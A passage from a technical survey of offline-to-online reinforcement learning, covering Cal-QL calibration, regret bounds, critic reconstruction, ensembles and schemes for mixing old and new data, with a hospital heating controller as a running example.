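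A reference value taken from a recorded return depends on luck, because each return comes from a single episode. On the kitchen tasks, Nakamoto and colleagues replaced the raw returns with predictions from a network trained on them, and performance hardly changed. Recordings that stop before the task has ended are harder to use because part of the return is missing. For the running robots, Nakamoto's team trained a separate Q-function for the behavior policy, bootstrapping from the next logged action. A hospital's heating system runs without episodes that end, so it would also need a learned reference value.

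### How much protection the floor gives

In the earlier example, a state had a good action that returns 8 and a bad one that returns 1, which CQL estimated at −2 and −4. Suppose the behavior policy earns 5 on average from that state. The pretrained policy takes the good action, so calibration requires that action's estimate to be at least 5. If it is exactly 5, the actor keeps choosing the good action and collecting 8, because trying the bad action can't raise that action's estimate above 1.

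Suppose a third action, also rated −4, returns 6. Each trial moves its estimate halfway to 6, so the estimate goes to 1, 3.5, 4.75 and 5.375. After the fourth trial, it exceeds the good action's estimate of 5, so the actor switches and the return falls from 8 to 6. The next time the agent tries the good action, that action's estimate rises to 6.5 and the actor switches back.

A dip is still possible, but it is 2 points deep instead of 7. In this one-state example, it cannot exceed 3, the gap between the pretrained policy's return and the reference value, because only actions better than the reference can overtake the good one. A weak reference policy gives little protection. If the reference value were 0.5 and the good action were rated at 0.5, even the action that returns 1 would eventually overtake it.

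A floor also doesn't lower estimates that are too high. In the two-state example, the critic assigned a value of 20 to an action that returns 0. The agent would still have chosen that action even if a floor had raised the other estimates to a sensible level.

### Regret from estimates that are too low or too high

Nakamoto and colleagues make this trade-off explicit by adding and subtracting the critic's highest estimate in the formula for cumulative regret:

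$$\mathrm{Reg}(K) = \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[V^{*}(s_0) - \max_a Q^{k}(s_0,a)\big]}_{\text{miscalibration}} + \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[\max_a Q^{k}(s_0,a) - V^{\pi_k}(s_0)\big]}_{\text{overestimation}}$$

Here s₀ is a starting state and Q^k is the critic in round k. During the dip in the CQL example, the best possible return was 8, the highest estimate was −1.5 and the policy earned 1. Miscalibration was therefore 8 − (−1.5) = 9.5 and overestimation was −1.5 − 1 = −2.5, which add up to a regret of 7. Calibration limits the miscalibration sum, because an estimate that is at least V^μ cannot be further below V* than V^μ is. Pessimism limits the overestimation sum, but lowering the estimates also increases the miscalibration sum, so a method needs some control over both.

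From this they derive an informal bound, which holds with high probability:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(K) = \tilde O\Big(\min\Big\{ C^{\mu}_{\pi^*} H\sqrt{dK\log|\mathcal F|},\;\; K\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^{*}(s_0)-V^{\mu}(s_0)\big] + H\sqrt{d_\mu K\log|\mathcal F|}\Big\}\Big)$$

K is the number of online rounds, H the length of an episode and |F| the number of candidate Q-functions. The rank d measures how complex the task is for those functions, and d_μ is the same measure for only the calibrated functions. The coefficient C compares the Bellman errors on the best policy's path with those on the offline data, so it is large when the data miss states the best policy visits. The Õ notation omits constants and logarithmic factors.

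The first expression in the braces grows with the square root of K, so the regret per round shrinks toward zero. The second includes the gap between the reference policy and the best policy, multiplied by K, so the gap adds the same amount to the regret per round however large K gets. That amount is small if the reference is nearly optimal, and the other term in the second expression doesn't involve the coverage coefficient. Good coverage or a good reference policy is therefore enough to keep regret low over a limited run. The corresponding bound for Hybrid RL, which skips offline training, has only the first expression, with a coefficient at least as large.

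The proof rests on strong assumptions. It concerns an idealized algorithm that plays episodes of fixed length, has as many offline samples as online rounds, fits its Q-functions by exact least squares, and then raises any value below the reference up to it. The task must have the simple structure that makes the rank d meaningful. The proof also assumes that every candidate Q-function is already pessimistic, and Nakamoto and colleagues leave open how CQL's penalty would produce such a set. Even if all these assumptions held, a bound on total regret would not rule out a short, deep drop in performance.

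### The 2023 results

The original experiments kept the offline data in the training batches throughout fine-tuning. On the eleven tasks, Cal-QL raised the average score from 44 to 90, while CQL raised it from 42 to 71. Cal-QL's regret was about half of CQL's. Cal-QL had the best final score on nine tasks, counting ties, and the lowest regret on eight.

| Task | CQL score | Cal-QL score | CQL regret | Cal-QL regret |
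|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, medium maze, diverse data | 65 → 98 | 75 → 98 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| AntMaze, large maze, diverse data | 25 → 87 | 33 → 95 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| FrankaKitchen, mixed data | 56 → 50 | 38 → 80 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Adroit pen | 55 → 13 | 79 → 99 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| Adroit door | 22 → 88 | 35 → 92 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Adroit ball | 6 → 69 | 3 → 98 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Average of all eleven | 42 → 71 | 44 → 90 | 0.41 | 0.22 |

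The benefit of calibration varies widely by task. The pen task alone accounts for about 8 points of the 19-point gap between the two final averages, and calibration made almost no difference on the medium mazes.

Nakamoto and colleagues traced this to the breadth of the data. They built a new dataset for the medium maze with a scripted controller that always walked from the same start to the same goal. On these narrow data, CQL's values were far too low, and when fine-tuning corrected them, its performance fell and did not recover. Cal-QL's performance did not drop when fine-tuning began. On the standard diverse dataset, the two algorithms behaved alike, and Cal-QL's value floor was almost never active.

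The reference value, which acts as a floor, explains the difference. Broad datasets often come from aimless behavior that earns little reward, so the floor is low and CQL's estimates are already above it. Narrow datasets often come from a competent policy, which makes the floor high, and a network that has seen only a small range of behavior is more likely to output values below it. The hospital's logs are probably narrow, since they record years of competent and rather repetitive control.

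On fifteen datasets of running robots, Cal-QL did not improve on CQL. Its average final score was 90, compared with 96 for CQL, and their regrets were 0.17 and 0.12 respectively. These were also the tasks on which Cal-QL had to use a learned reference value as its floor, so the floor may have been less accurate, or the tasks may not have needed one.

### Calibration without the offline data

Cal-QL has done much worse in later tests that discarded the offline data, such as the kitchen-partial runs described earlier. In those runs, Zhou and colleagues found that Cal-QL's values on the offline data diverged less than those of CQL and IQL. They attribute this to calibration, and they use Cal-QL for most of the pretraining in their own method.

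The protection is incomplete, probably because the definition covers only states in the dataset, while the downward spiral begins with low values at states outside it. The floor may also drop during fine-tuning because Cal-QL computes reference values for new episodes from those episodes' returns. Once the robot starts failing, the floor at the new states is close to zero.

Cho and colleagues measured the early drop on six tasks, again without offline data. Within the first 100,000 steps, Cal-QL lost 34.5 points on average and CQL lost 38.5. Cal-QL fell to zero on both kitchen tasks and on the door task. On the pen task it lost 33 of its 75 points, while CQL fell to zero. They also varied the weight of Cal-QL's penalty. Some weights reduced the collapse in the two large mazes, but none worked consistently across tasks.

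These results are consistent with the 2023 results. When every batch includes offline data, the critic keeps training on the states where it is calibrated, and the lower bound on its value estimates there stays where offline training set it. Calibration and offline replay seem to work together, and calibration alone is a weak safeguard.

### Rebuilding the critic from the policy

A more drastic option is to discard the offline critic. In *Actor-Critic Alignment for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Yu and Zhang (2023) argue that offline training often produces a reliable policy but an unreliable critic, so they construct a new critic that agrees with the policy.

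The construction relies on a property of SAC, which rewards the actor for randomness as well as for return. A number called the temperature, written η here, sets the weight of that bonus. For a given critic, the ideal SAC policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/η). Solving for Q gives

$$Q(s,a) = \eta \log \pi(a|s) + Z(s),$$

where Z(s) can be any number that is the same for all actions in the state. Actor-Critic Alignment (ACA) sets η to 1 and inserts the pretrained policy π₀. It then trains only Z, on the offline data, to make the Bellman errors of the new critic small.

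If the pretrained policy takes the good action with probability 0.9 and the bad one with probability 0.1, the logarithms are about −0.1 and −2.3. The new critic therefore values the good action 2.2 higher, whatever Z is. This ranking is correct and gives no immediate reason to change the actor. But the new critic's values don't reflect the real difference in return, which is 7. If the policy had favored the bad action, the new critic would have given that action the higher value.

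During online fine-tuning, the critic becomes log π₀(a|s) + R(s, a), where R is a network that starts equal to Z and can then learn from experience to assign different values to different actions. The first term stays fixed, so it still adds more value to actions that the pretrained policy is more likely to take.

To isolate the critic's role, Yu and Zhang pretrained on medium-quality Hopper data, froze the critic, and updated only the actor, using states recorded from a randomly moving robot. The score fell with the original critic but held steady with the rebuilt one. When the policy and critic came from CQL, the score also fell, and the rebuilt critic slowed the fall but did not stop it. Since the critic was frozen and the agent collected no new data, the fall must have come from errors already in the critic when offline training ended.

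In full fine-tuning, ACA's advantage over keeping the original critics was largest for policies trained on expert data. After 100,000 steps of SAC with the original critics, these policies had lost 55 points on HalfCheetah, 83 on Hopper and 40 on Walker2d. With ACA, all three finished within 1.5 points of their starting scores. Across fifteen datasets, scores rose by an average of 18.6 points with ACA and fell by 4.7 with the original critics. Yu and Zhang also ran ACA without the offline data on nine of these datasets, and the average final score fell only slightly, from 93.9 to 93.5.

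Log π₀ also pulls the actor toward old behavior, so that pull alone might explain the benefit. One ablation kept the pull in the actor's objective but used an ordinary critic that started from the offline values, and performance on Hopper clearly dropped. It also dropped when ACA's formula was used with R initialized from the old critic. Replacing π₀ with a slowly updated copy of the current policy failed at every update speed tested. The paper's explanation is that once the policy gets worse, the moving copy builds the decline into the critic.

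Training a new critic from scratch is much riskier. Policy-only reinforcement learning fine-tuning (PORL), a method from 2025, collects data with the pretrained policy and trains a randomly initialized critic on it before updating the policy. In tests by Cho and colleagues, who had to reimplement it, PORL lost 47 points on average in the first 100,000 steps, the most of any method they compared. It still finished at 79, ahead of Cal-QL at 69. The old critic's errors evidently limit later learning, but a new critic trained on only a little of the pretrained policy's behavior cannot prevent that policy from getting worse at first.

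### Re-evaluating the policy without pessimism

ACA's critic contains no information about how much better one action is than another. In *Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL*, Luo, Xie and colleagues (2024) try to recover some of that information from the offline data. They hold the pretrained policy fixed and train a new critic to evaluate it, using ordinary Bellman targets and no penalty. The resulting values should be close to the policy's true returns as long as the data cover the states and actions the policy visits.

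That proviso excludes most of the actions the actor might switch to. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned with the re-evaluated critic alone, performance fell sharply at the start and did not recover, whether they froze the critic or kept updating it. Lee and colleagues had seen a similar collapse with a non-pessimistic critic on data from skilled policies. The critic therefore needs both values on a realistic scale and higher ratings for the policy's own actions than for the alternatives.

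A second step, *value alignment*, takes care of this. It uses the policy's most likely action, â, as an anchor and leaves the value of that action alone. Every other action gets a ceiling:

$$Q'(s,a) = \min\Big( Q(s,\hat a) - \eta\big[\log\pi_0(\hat a|s) - \log\pi_0(a|s)\big],\;\; Q(s,a)\Big)$$

Suppose re-evaluation correctly values the good action at 8 but overestimates the bad one at 12. With the same probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and a temperature of 1, the bad action's value is lowered to its ceiling of 8 − 2.2 = 5.8. If re-evaluation had put the bad action at 1, its value would have stayed at 1, and the critic would have kept the true gap of 7, which ACA discards. Policies that always choose a single action, such as those from TD3+BC, have no such probabilities, so the ceiling depends on an action's distance from the policy's choice.

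Which steps an agent needs depends on how it was trained offline. TD3+BC and AWAC train their critics with ordinary targets, so Luo and colleagues skip re-evaluation for them and only perform alignment. IQL needs both steps. CQL's actor and critic already agree with each other, and for its policies a third component, a penalty during fine-tuning for moving away from the best policy found so far, was often enough by itself. These policies improved faster when Luo and colleagues also reconstructed the critic.

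The correction can also make a policy worse before online learning starts, because the actor keeps training during alignment. Most policies stayed the same or improved slightly, but the scores of two TD3+BC policies fell, from 92 to 79 on HalfCheetah and from 59 to 50 on Hopper.

Luo and colleagues compared the methods on twelve datasets of running robots, with 100,000 online steps. Their SAC version gained 18.8 points on average, ACA 12.5 and Cal-QL 9.4. This ranking should be read with some caution because Cal-QL has no advantage over plain CQL on running robots, and the winning method included the penalty on policy change. On the two large mazes, their SAC version reached only 44 and 40 after 200,000 steps, while Nakamoto and colleagues report 90 and 95 for Cal-QL, though with five times as many steps. The published tests of both reconstruction methods are on running robots and mazes,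 so it is unclear whether either would have prevented Cal-QL's collapse in the kitchen.

### Letting disagreement set the pessimism

The methods so far repair a critic that a fixed penalty has distorted. An *ensemble*, a group of critics trained on the same data from different random starting weights, can avoid the fixed penalty. *ENOTO* (2023) trains N critics and uses their lowest estimate in the Bellman target. Where the data are plentiful, the critics' estimates are close, so the lowest is hardly pessimistic. For example, estimates of 7.8, 8.0 and 8.2 give a target value of 7.8. For an action missing from the data, the estimates might be −3, 4 and 11, which give −3. As online data arrive, the estimates for the new actions get closer and the pessimism fades without any change to the settings.

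Pessimism from offline training may fade too slowly online. *ENOTO* reports that continuing with the offline algorithm and its ensemble is stable but slow to improve, so it switches to an online algorithm, keeps the ensemble, and compares less pessimistic ways of combining the ensemble's estimates into a target. In its tests on running robots, the combination of these changes was more stable, learned faster and reached higher final scores than earlier methods. RO2O, which Wen, Yu and colleagues proposed in 2024, also uses an ensemble to measure uncertainty. It adds training for smoothness, so that a small change in a state does not produce a large change in values or actions.

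The number of critics becomes the new setting to tune, and Wang and colleagues found no single number that suited every robot in their tests. An ensemble also doesn't reliably prevent the early drop in performance. Lee and colleagues' method combines an ensemble of CQL critics with selective replay of old data. In runs by Luo and colleagues, it reached an average score of 100, close to the 103 of Luo and colleagues' own method, but its performance often fell steeply at the start of fine-tuning.

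## How should old and new data be mixed during fine-tuning?

Suppose the hospital's logs hold a million transitions, and three and a half days of online control have added 5,000 more. If the algorithm puts everything into one buffer and draws a batch of 256 at random, the expected number of new transitions in it is

$$256 \times \frac{5{,}000}{1{,}005{,}000} \approx 1.3.$$

If the algorithm draws half of each batch from the old data and half from the new, each batch holds 128 new transitions, and the algorithm uses each new transition 200 times as often as each old one. If it sampled uniformly from all the data instead, new transitions would not fill half a batch until the controller had made a million decisions, which would take almost two years.

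Fine-tuning with too little old data can destroy the pretrained skill, as in the kitchen runs described earlier, but a small share may be enough to prevent this. In *ROAD*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned IQL policies on three kitchen tasks with fixed shares of old data. The average score was about 5 with no old data and 45 when old data made up a tenth of each batch.

Too much old data slows learning. Zhao, Boney and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Behavior Cloning Regularization for Stable Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, found that keeping the whole dataset in one buffer hurt fine-tuning on running robots, even when half of the data came from an expert. They deleted a random 95 percent of it before starting online fine-tuning. Keeping the episodes with the highest returns, instead of a random sample, made little difference. In the hospital, deleting 95 percent would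 leave 50,000 old transitions, and a uniformly sampled batch would hold 23 new ones.

### Balanced replay

*Balanced replay*, from Lee and colleagues, keeps all the old data but draws the relevant part more often. It measures relevance with the density ratio

$$w(s,a) = \frac{d^{\text{on}}(s,a)}{d^{\text{off}}(s,a)},$$

where d^on and d^off are the frequencies of a state and action in the online and offline data. If a certain boiler setting on a mild night makes up 3 in 10,000 new transitions and 1 in 10,000 old ones, its ratio is 3.

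Nobody can count such frequencies when states and actions are continuous, so the method trains a network to estimate the ratio from samples of both datasets. Apart from a constant, the training objective simplifies to

$$\max_w\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{on}}\Big[\log\frac{w(s,a)}{1+w(s,a)}\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{off}}\Big[\log\frac{1}{1+w(s,a)}\Big].$$

This is the objective of an ordinary classifier that predicts whether a transition is new or old, where w/(1 + w) is the probability that it is new. For the boiler setting, the best prediction is 3/4, so the ratio w is 3.

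The algorithm then draws each transition with a probability proportional to its priority. Raw ratios vary too much to serve as priorities, so Lee and colleagues raise them to the power 1/T and divide by the average over the old data. They set T to 5 for running robots, so a transition with a ratio of 32 gets only twice the priority of one with a ratio of 1.

A new transition has no estimated ratio when it arrives. The old data start with a priority of 1, and the first thousand new transitions get a priority high enough to make up a chosen share of the draws, either half or three quarters. With a million old transitions and a share of half, that priority is 1,000. After the algorithm uses a transition once, the estimated ratio replaces its starting priority.

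The priorities change as the agent learns. For Walker2d policies pretrained on random movements, the share of old data in the batches fell quickly because the agent soon stopped moving randomly. Expert transitions stayed useful throughout for policies pretrained on a mixture of medium and expert data. However, the priorities may lag behind a fast-changing policy, since the online data come from every policy used since fine-tuning began.

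### The pessimistic ensemble

Even with relevant data, a critic can still overrate an unfamiliar action in a new state. Lee and colleagues therefore pretrain five CQL agents separately and merge them. The merged critic averages the five value estimates, and the merged policy is a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the mixture of the five policies.

Suppose all five critics assign a familiar action a value of 0. Four of them assign an unseen action −4, but the fifth assigns it 6. An agent with only the fifth critic would choose the unseen action. The merged agent would choose the familiar one, because the unseen action's average value is −2.

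Fine-tuning then uses plain SAC without CQL's penalty, so the pessimism fades as data arrive. On HalfCheetah, keeping the penalty online stopped the agent from improving, but Nakamoto and colleagues found that dropping it lowered the average score across their eleven tasks. The ensemble and the selective replay may explain the difference, as may the tasks, since running robots receive rewards far more often.

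Lee and colleagues tested the full method on twelve datasets of running robots, with 250,000 online steps and four runs each. On most of them, it learned faster and reached a higher final score than AWAC, plain SAC fine-tuning and SAC from scratch. They also tested it on three camera-based robot-arm tasks, after replacing half of each dataset with random movements. The method learned all three within 40,000 to 80,000 steps, whereas CQL fine-tuned on new data alone failed in some of its eight runs. Even the successful agents' scores fell at first and took about 200 attempts to recover.

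Balanced replay and the ensemble both contributed. On Walker2d with random data, agents with the ensemble improved slowly and erratically when they sampled uniformly or used only new data. With balanced replay, performance rose as the ensemble grew from one agent to two and then five. In another test, the researchers replaced the actions in online transitions with random ones, and the ensemble was better than a single critic at giving the random actions lower values.

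A longer experiment suggests that varied old data can help more than higher-quality old data. After a million online steps, HalfCheetah agents pretrained on random movements reached a return of about 15,000, compared with 12,000 for agents pretrained on medium-quality data. Lee and colleagues suspect that a critic trained on more varied data generalizes better. They also warn that fine-tuning without the penalty can be unstable at first when the data lack variety, and they recommend more conservative methods where safety matters much more than speed.

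### Half old, half new, and no pretraining

Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, asked whether the offline phase is needed. Their algorithm, reinforcement learning with prior data (RLPD), starts with randomly initialized networks, acts from the first step, and draws half of every batch from old data and half from new. It has no pessimism penalty and no constraint keeping the policy close to the recorded actions.

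Plain SAC with an even split was unstable on hard tasks because the critic's values diverged. RLPD adds *layer normalization*, which rescales the signals inside a network to a fixed size. Let ψ be the rescaled signals in the critic's last hidden layer, with a length of at most 1, and let w now stand for the weights of the output layer. Then

$$|Q(s,a)| = |w^\top \mathrm{relu}(\psi(s,a))| \le \|w\|\,\|\mathrm{relu}(\psi(s,a))\| \le \|w\|,$$

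where relu sets negative numbers to zero. The same limit applies to every action, including those missing from the data, so an unfamiliar action is unlikely to get a value far above anything in the log. The value can still be too high, as it was for the boiler shutdown, and RLPD relies on the agent to try such actions and correct the estimate. It also trains ten critics and makes many updates after each step, which spreads information from the old data through the value estimates faster.

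Across 21 tasks with ten runs each, RLPD matched or beat the best earlier methods, all of which used an offline phase. It solved all six AntMaze tasks within 300,000 steps, less than a third of the earlier methods' budget. On the Adroit door task, it scored 2.5 times the best earlier result. Layer normalization mattered most when data were scarce. With the Adroit datasets cut from 500 episodes to 22 human demonstrations, RLPD still beat the earlier methods, but without layer normalization it made no progress on any of the three tasks.

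Ball and colleagues also compared the even split with a single buffer initially filled with old data. With large amounts of medium-quality data from running tasks, the single buffer helped the agent early on but limited its performance later. The exact share of old data mattered less. Reducing it to a quarter of each batch slightly raised the final score on one Walker2d task, but made learning slower and less consistent where rewards were rare.

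RLPD weakened the case for pretraining. The offline phase had looked essential because, in the comparison by Nakamoto and colleagues, SAC with offline data in its buffer did far worse than pretrained and fine-tuned CQL. But RLPD is also a version of SAC with offline data, so some of that gap probably came from the SAC baseline's unstable critic. If an untrained agent can reach the same level in the same number of steps, the main remaining benefit of pretraining is better performance early in the online phase, which is when pretrained policies tend to collapse.

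Early performance is also RLPD's weakest point. It needed roughly 10,000 steps to catch up with the pretrained methods. Those steps are harmless in a simulated maze, but in the hospital they would take a week, and the boiler and fans would start on random settings. The relative worst drop would not reflect this harm because the starting score is near zero, so cumulative regret or the absolute score over the first days would be a fairer comparison.

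Taking the lower of two critics' estimates in the Bellman target is a common safeguard, but it made RLPD worse in the hardest maze. Ball and colleagues recommend testing such choices on each task. In a hospital, each test would mean starting again from random behavior, so tuning adds to the risk. An offline phase can remove the random start. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives RLPD an offline phase of a million updates on the old data, then keeps the even split between old and new data once the agent goes online.

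### Why a simple mixture can work

*Hybrid RL* (2022) gives a theoretical explanation. Its algorithm, Hy-Q, starts with all Q-values at zero. In each of T rounds, it takes the actions with the highest current Q-values, collects one new transition for each step of the episode, and refits the Q-function to all old and new data by least squares. The offline dataset holds T transitions for each step, so the mixture is almost entirely old at first and evenly split by the last round.

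Like the analysis of Cal-QL, the analysis splits regret into a part from miscalibration and a part from overestimation. The old data limit miscalibration if they cover the states and actions the best policy would visit. New data limit overestimation because the agent collects them by following the current policy. The old data therefore don't need to cover bad actions, and the algorithm doesn't need pessimism.

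The coverage condition is a limit on the coefficient C, which appeared in a similar form in the bound for Cal-QL:

$$C = \max_{f}\; \frac{\sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\mathcal{T}f_{h+1} - f_h\big]}{\sqrt{\sum_h \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(\mathcal{T}f_{h+1} - f_h)^2\big]}}$$

Here f is any candidate Q-function, and 𝒯f_{h+1} − f_h is its Bellman error at step h of the episode. The numerator adds up the errors along the best policy's path, and the denominator measures their size on the old data D. Regret then grows in proportion to C√T. For tasks with a limited number of states and actions, *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* (2023) proves that an agent with both old and new data can need fewer samples than one with either alone.

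Like RLPD, Hy-Q corrects its overestimate of an action's value by taking the action and learning from the result. Under Hy-Q's bound, a hospital boiler shutdown is just one bad round among many, even though it would leave patients in cold wards.

### Old data from a slightly different environment

*Hybrid RL* assumes that the environment has not changed since the log was recorded. This assumption fails if a hospital has since replaced its windows or uses another hospital's logs. Pooling such data without accounting for the difference can cause regret that never levels off.

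Zhang and Sinclair (2026), in *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*, work out when these data still help. In their model, the probability of each next state is a weighted sum of d known patterns:

$$P(s'|s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \theta_i\, \phi_i(s'|s,a).$$

The agent knows the patterns φ but not the weights θ. The old environment has different weights, at a distance of at most Δ from θ.

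Their algorithm estimates the current weights twice, once from new data alone and once from all the data. It draws a region of plausible weights around each estimate and plans with the most favorable weights that lie in both regions. Informative old data make the second region small, which speeds up learning. If Δ is large, the second region must be wide, and the new data alone determine the plan.

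With K online episodes and M old ones, and leaving out constants, logarithmic factors, the episode length and the number of patterns, the regret is at most about

$$\min\Big\{\sqrt{K}\,\Big(1 + \Delta\sqrt{M/\tau}\Big)\sqrt{\log\big(1 + K/(\tau M)\big)},\;\; \sqrt{K}\Big\}.$$

The coverage τ measures how much information an average old episode provides about whatever the old data cover worst. The second expression is the bound for learning from new data alone, so bad old data cannot make the guarantee worse. The first expression is much smaller only if τM is well above K and Δ/τ is well below 1/√K.

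With good coverage and 1,000 online episodes, that means far more than 1,000 old episodes and a Δ well below 0.03, again ignoring constants. With a million old episodes and a Δ of at most 0.001, regret would grow only with the logarithm of K. The largest tolerable Δ shrinks as the online phase gets longer, because a fixed bias adds the same regret in every episode, while an agent that learns from new data alone makes ever smaller mistakes.

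When the environment has changed, it is no longer enough for the old data to cover one good policy. Zhang and Sinclair construct a counterexample in which the old data cover the best policy for the old environment but reveal little about the best policy for the new one. This is a problem for the hospital, whose logs are narrow. In their simulations, the algorithm did no worse than online-only learning when the shift was large and much better when it was small. But the algorithm requires Δ as an input, and a building's engineers would have trouble estimating it before the controller had run.

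### Ratios that adapt during training

As early as 2018, the robot-grasping system QT-Opt raised the share of new data from 1 to 50 percent on a schedule. Newer methods adjust the mixture based on what happens during training.

The Adaptive Replay Buffer (ARB), which Song, Lee and Park (2025) proposed in *Adaptive Replay Buffer for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, replaces the ratio network of balanced replay with a simpler calculation. The current policy already assigns a probability to every recorded action. ARB averages the logarithms of these probabilities over an episode of L steps and gives every transition in that episode the weight

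$$\omega = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\lambda L}\sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t|s_t)\Big).$$

If one episode's average is one unit higher than another's, its transitions get 7.4 times the weight when λ is 0.5, but only 1.2 times when λ is 5. The formula doesn't account for how often the agent now visits a state, so a frosty night in the log can still get a high weight in July if the current policy would act as the old controls did. This may help the agent continue to perform well in winter.

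Song and colleagues tested ARB with three fine-tuning algorithms, including Cal-QL, and four runs per task. The table shows the average scores.

| Old data | Uniform draws | Even split | Best 50,000 old transitions only | Balanced replay | ARB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running, random | 19 | 23 | 17 | 21 | 32 |
| Running, medium-replay | 75 | 75 | 81 | 77 | 87 |
| Running, medium | 70 | 82 | 80 | 80 | 87 |
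| Running, medium-expert | 98 | 98 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| AntMaze | 79 | 85 | 76 | 82 | 88 |

ARB helped most when the old data were poor and hardly at all when they included expert behavior. Balanced replay, tested here without its ensemble of CQL agents, did about as well as an even split of old and new data. Keeping only the best old transitions lowered Cal-QL's score in the mazes from 77 to 57. A maze agent has to piece together a route from many mediocre ones, so low-scoring episodes can contain parts it needs.

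ARB's weights also need limits, so the method caps the log-probabilities at 7. With a cap of 12, the average score in one large maze fell from 82 to 30, which Song and colleagues attribute to the algorithm repeatedly drawing a small part of the data.

ROAD, the method of Yang and colleagues, adjusts only the share of old data and treats the choice as a *bandit problem*, in which an algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options and learns which pays best. The options are shares from 10 to 50 percent. ROAD picks the share with the best recent results, plus a bonus for shares it has rarely tried, and scores each choice by

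$$R = \Delta_{\text{off}} - \kappa\,\Delta_{\text{on}}.$$

Each Δ is the critic's average value for the current policy's actions minus its average value for the recorded actions, with Δ_off measured in old states and Δ_on in new ones. If the policy's actions average 9 in old states and the recorded actions average 7, Δ_off is 2. If the averages in new states are 12 and 9, Δ_on is 3, and with κ at 1 the score is −1. The reasoning is that the critic's estimates are reliable in old states, so an advantage there reflects real progress, while a large advantage in new states early in fine-tuning is probably overestimation.

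On 24 tasks with IQL, ROAD averaged 72. The best fixed share of old data, 10 percent, averaged 62, as did balanced replay. A schedule that lowered the share from 50 to 10 percent averaged 59, and random choices averaged 58. Each of the six fixed shares, including zero, beat the other five on at least one task. Picking the best fixed share for each task in hindsight would have averaged 66, so ROAD's advantage seems to come partly from changing the share during training.

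These differences are noisy, with only four runs per task. On one Hopper dataset, the fixed shares scored between 47 and 76, with standard deviations across runs as high as 29. The results also seem to conflict with Ball and colleagues' finding that the share hardly matters. RLPD's steadier critic may make it less sensitive to the mixture, although Yang and colleagues report that ROAD matched or beat the best fixed share in RLPD too.

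ROAD's score comes from the critic alone, without measured returns, so if the critic is wrong about the old states, the bandit will favor the wrong mix of old and new data. Yang and colleagues expect the score to be less reliable when the dataset is very small or narrow, as the hospital's may be. Neither ROAD nor ARB checks whether the environment has changed. ARB gives a past winter night a high weight if the current policy would repeat what the old controls did that night, even if the hospital has since replaced its windows.

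## Can the offline data be discarded?

Keeping the old data isn't always possible. *Freeze, Don't Clone* lists storage limits, privacy, licensing and deployment requirements as obstacles. For instance, a company that trained a heating controller on one hospital's logs might want to install it in another hospital but have no right to take the logs there. A million transitions from a boiler take up little space, but Zhou and colleagues point out that training on a large, varied dataset throughout fine-tuning is slow and expensive. They also argue that old data hold back learning in the later stages.

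### What the old data contribute

Keeping the offline data stabilizes the agent early in fine-tuning. When Zhou and colleagues cut the share of offline data from 25 percent to zero in the Cal-QL test described earlier, performance fell, as did the critic's accuracy on those data. Cho and colleagues compared CQL with and without offline data on four tasks. Without the offline data, the success rate often dropped sharply as soon as fine-tuning began, except on the Adroit door task, where it was already low.

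Later in fine-tuning, the old data seem less useful. On three tasks, Zhou and colleagues found that Cal-QL with old data improved much more slowly than RLPD, which skips pretraining. This casts some doubt on pretraining, but it doesn't show that the old data caused the slower improvement, because RLPD uses them too. The difference may come from the pessimistic penalty, which Cal-QL keeps online and RLPD lacks. Cho and colleagues tested the penalty separately by fine-tuning CQL with and without it, using only new data. The version without the penalty performed at least as well by the end on all four tasks.

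Two other experiments varied only the data. When Zhou and colleagues loaded the whole offline dataset into the buffer of their own method, which has no penalty, the old data did not help on average and slightly slowed later learning. An even split between old and new data might have done better. *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared an even split with new data alone. Average scores generally rose without the old data, but the results varied more. The penalty therefore seems to slow late learning more than the old data do.

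### Warm-start reinforcement learning

Warm-start reinforcement learning (WSRL), introduced by Zhou and colleagues, drops both the old data and the penalty. It starts with a policy and critic pretrained by an offline algorithm, usually Cal-QL, and an empty replay buffer. During a *warmup* of 5,000 steps, the pretrained policy acts and fills the buffer while both networks stay frozen. After that, ordinary SAC trains both networks on everything in the buffer, with four critic updates and one actor update per step.

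WSRL trains ten critics. For each update it picks two of them at random, i and j, and uses the lower estimate in the Bellman target:

$$y = r + \gamma \min\big(\bar Q_i(s',a'),\, \bar Q_j(s',a')\big)$$

This guards against the overestimation that frequent updates can cause. It is much milder than taking the lowest of all ten targets, which Wang and colleagues found far too pessimistic on two running robots. In the mazes, WSRL takes the highest of the ten instead, because those tasks seem to need more optimism.

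The warmup data initially take the place of the offline data. They make up almost all of each batch just after the warmup, half after 5,000 more steps, and a tenth after 45,000. Because the pretrained policy collected them, they resemble the offline data more than a changing policy's experience would, so the critic's values for them are less pessimistic. Bootstrapping from those values is less likely to start the downward spiral. In one large maze, the warmup kept the critic's values from collapsing, and the critic's errors on the offline data stayed small even though it no longer trained on those data.

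In the hospital, the pretrained policy would be in control for the three and a half days of warmup and would not be updated, so learning would pose no risk during that time.

Zhou and colleagues compared WSRL with other methods on seven tasks, discarding the offline data before fine-tuning. CQL, IQL and Cal-QL failed, while WSRL learned quickly and reached higher final performance. WSRL also matched or outperformed Cal-QL and RLPD when those methods kept the offline data, even when they used ten critics and four updates per step.

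### Which parts of WSRL matter

Without the warmup, WSRL did worse or became much more erratic on the three tasks tested. One possible reason is overfitting. WSRL draws 1,024 samples from its buffer after every step, so if the buffer held only 100 transitions, it would use each one about ten times per step. With 5,000 warmup transitions already in the buffer, it would use each about once every five steps.

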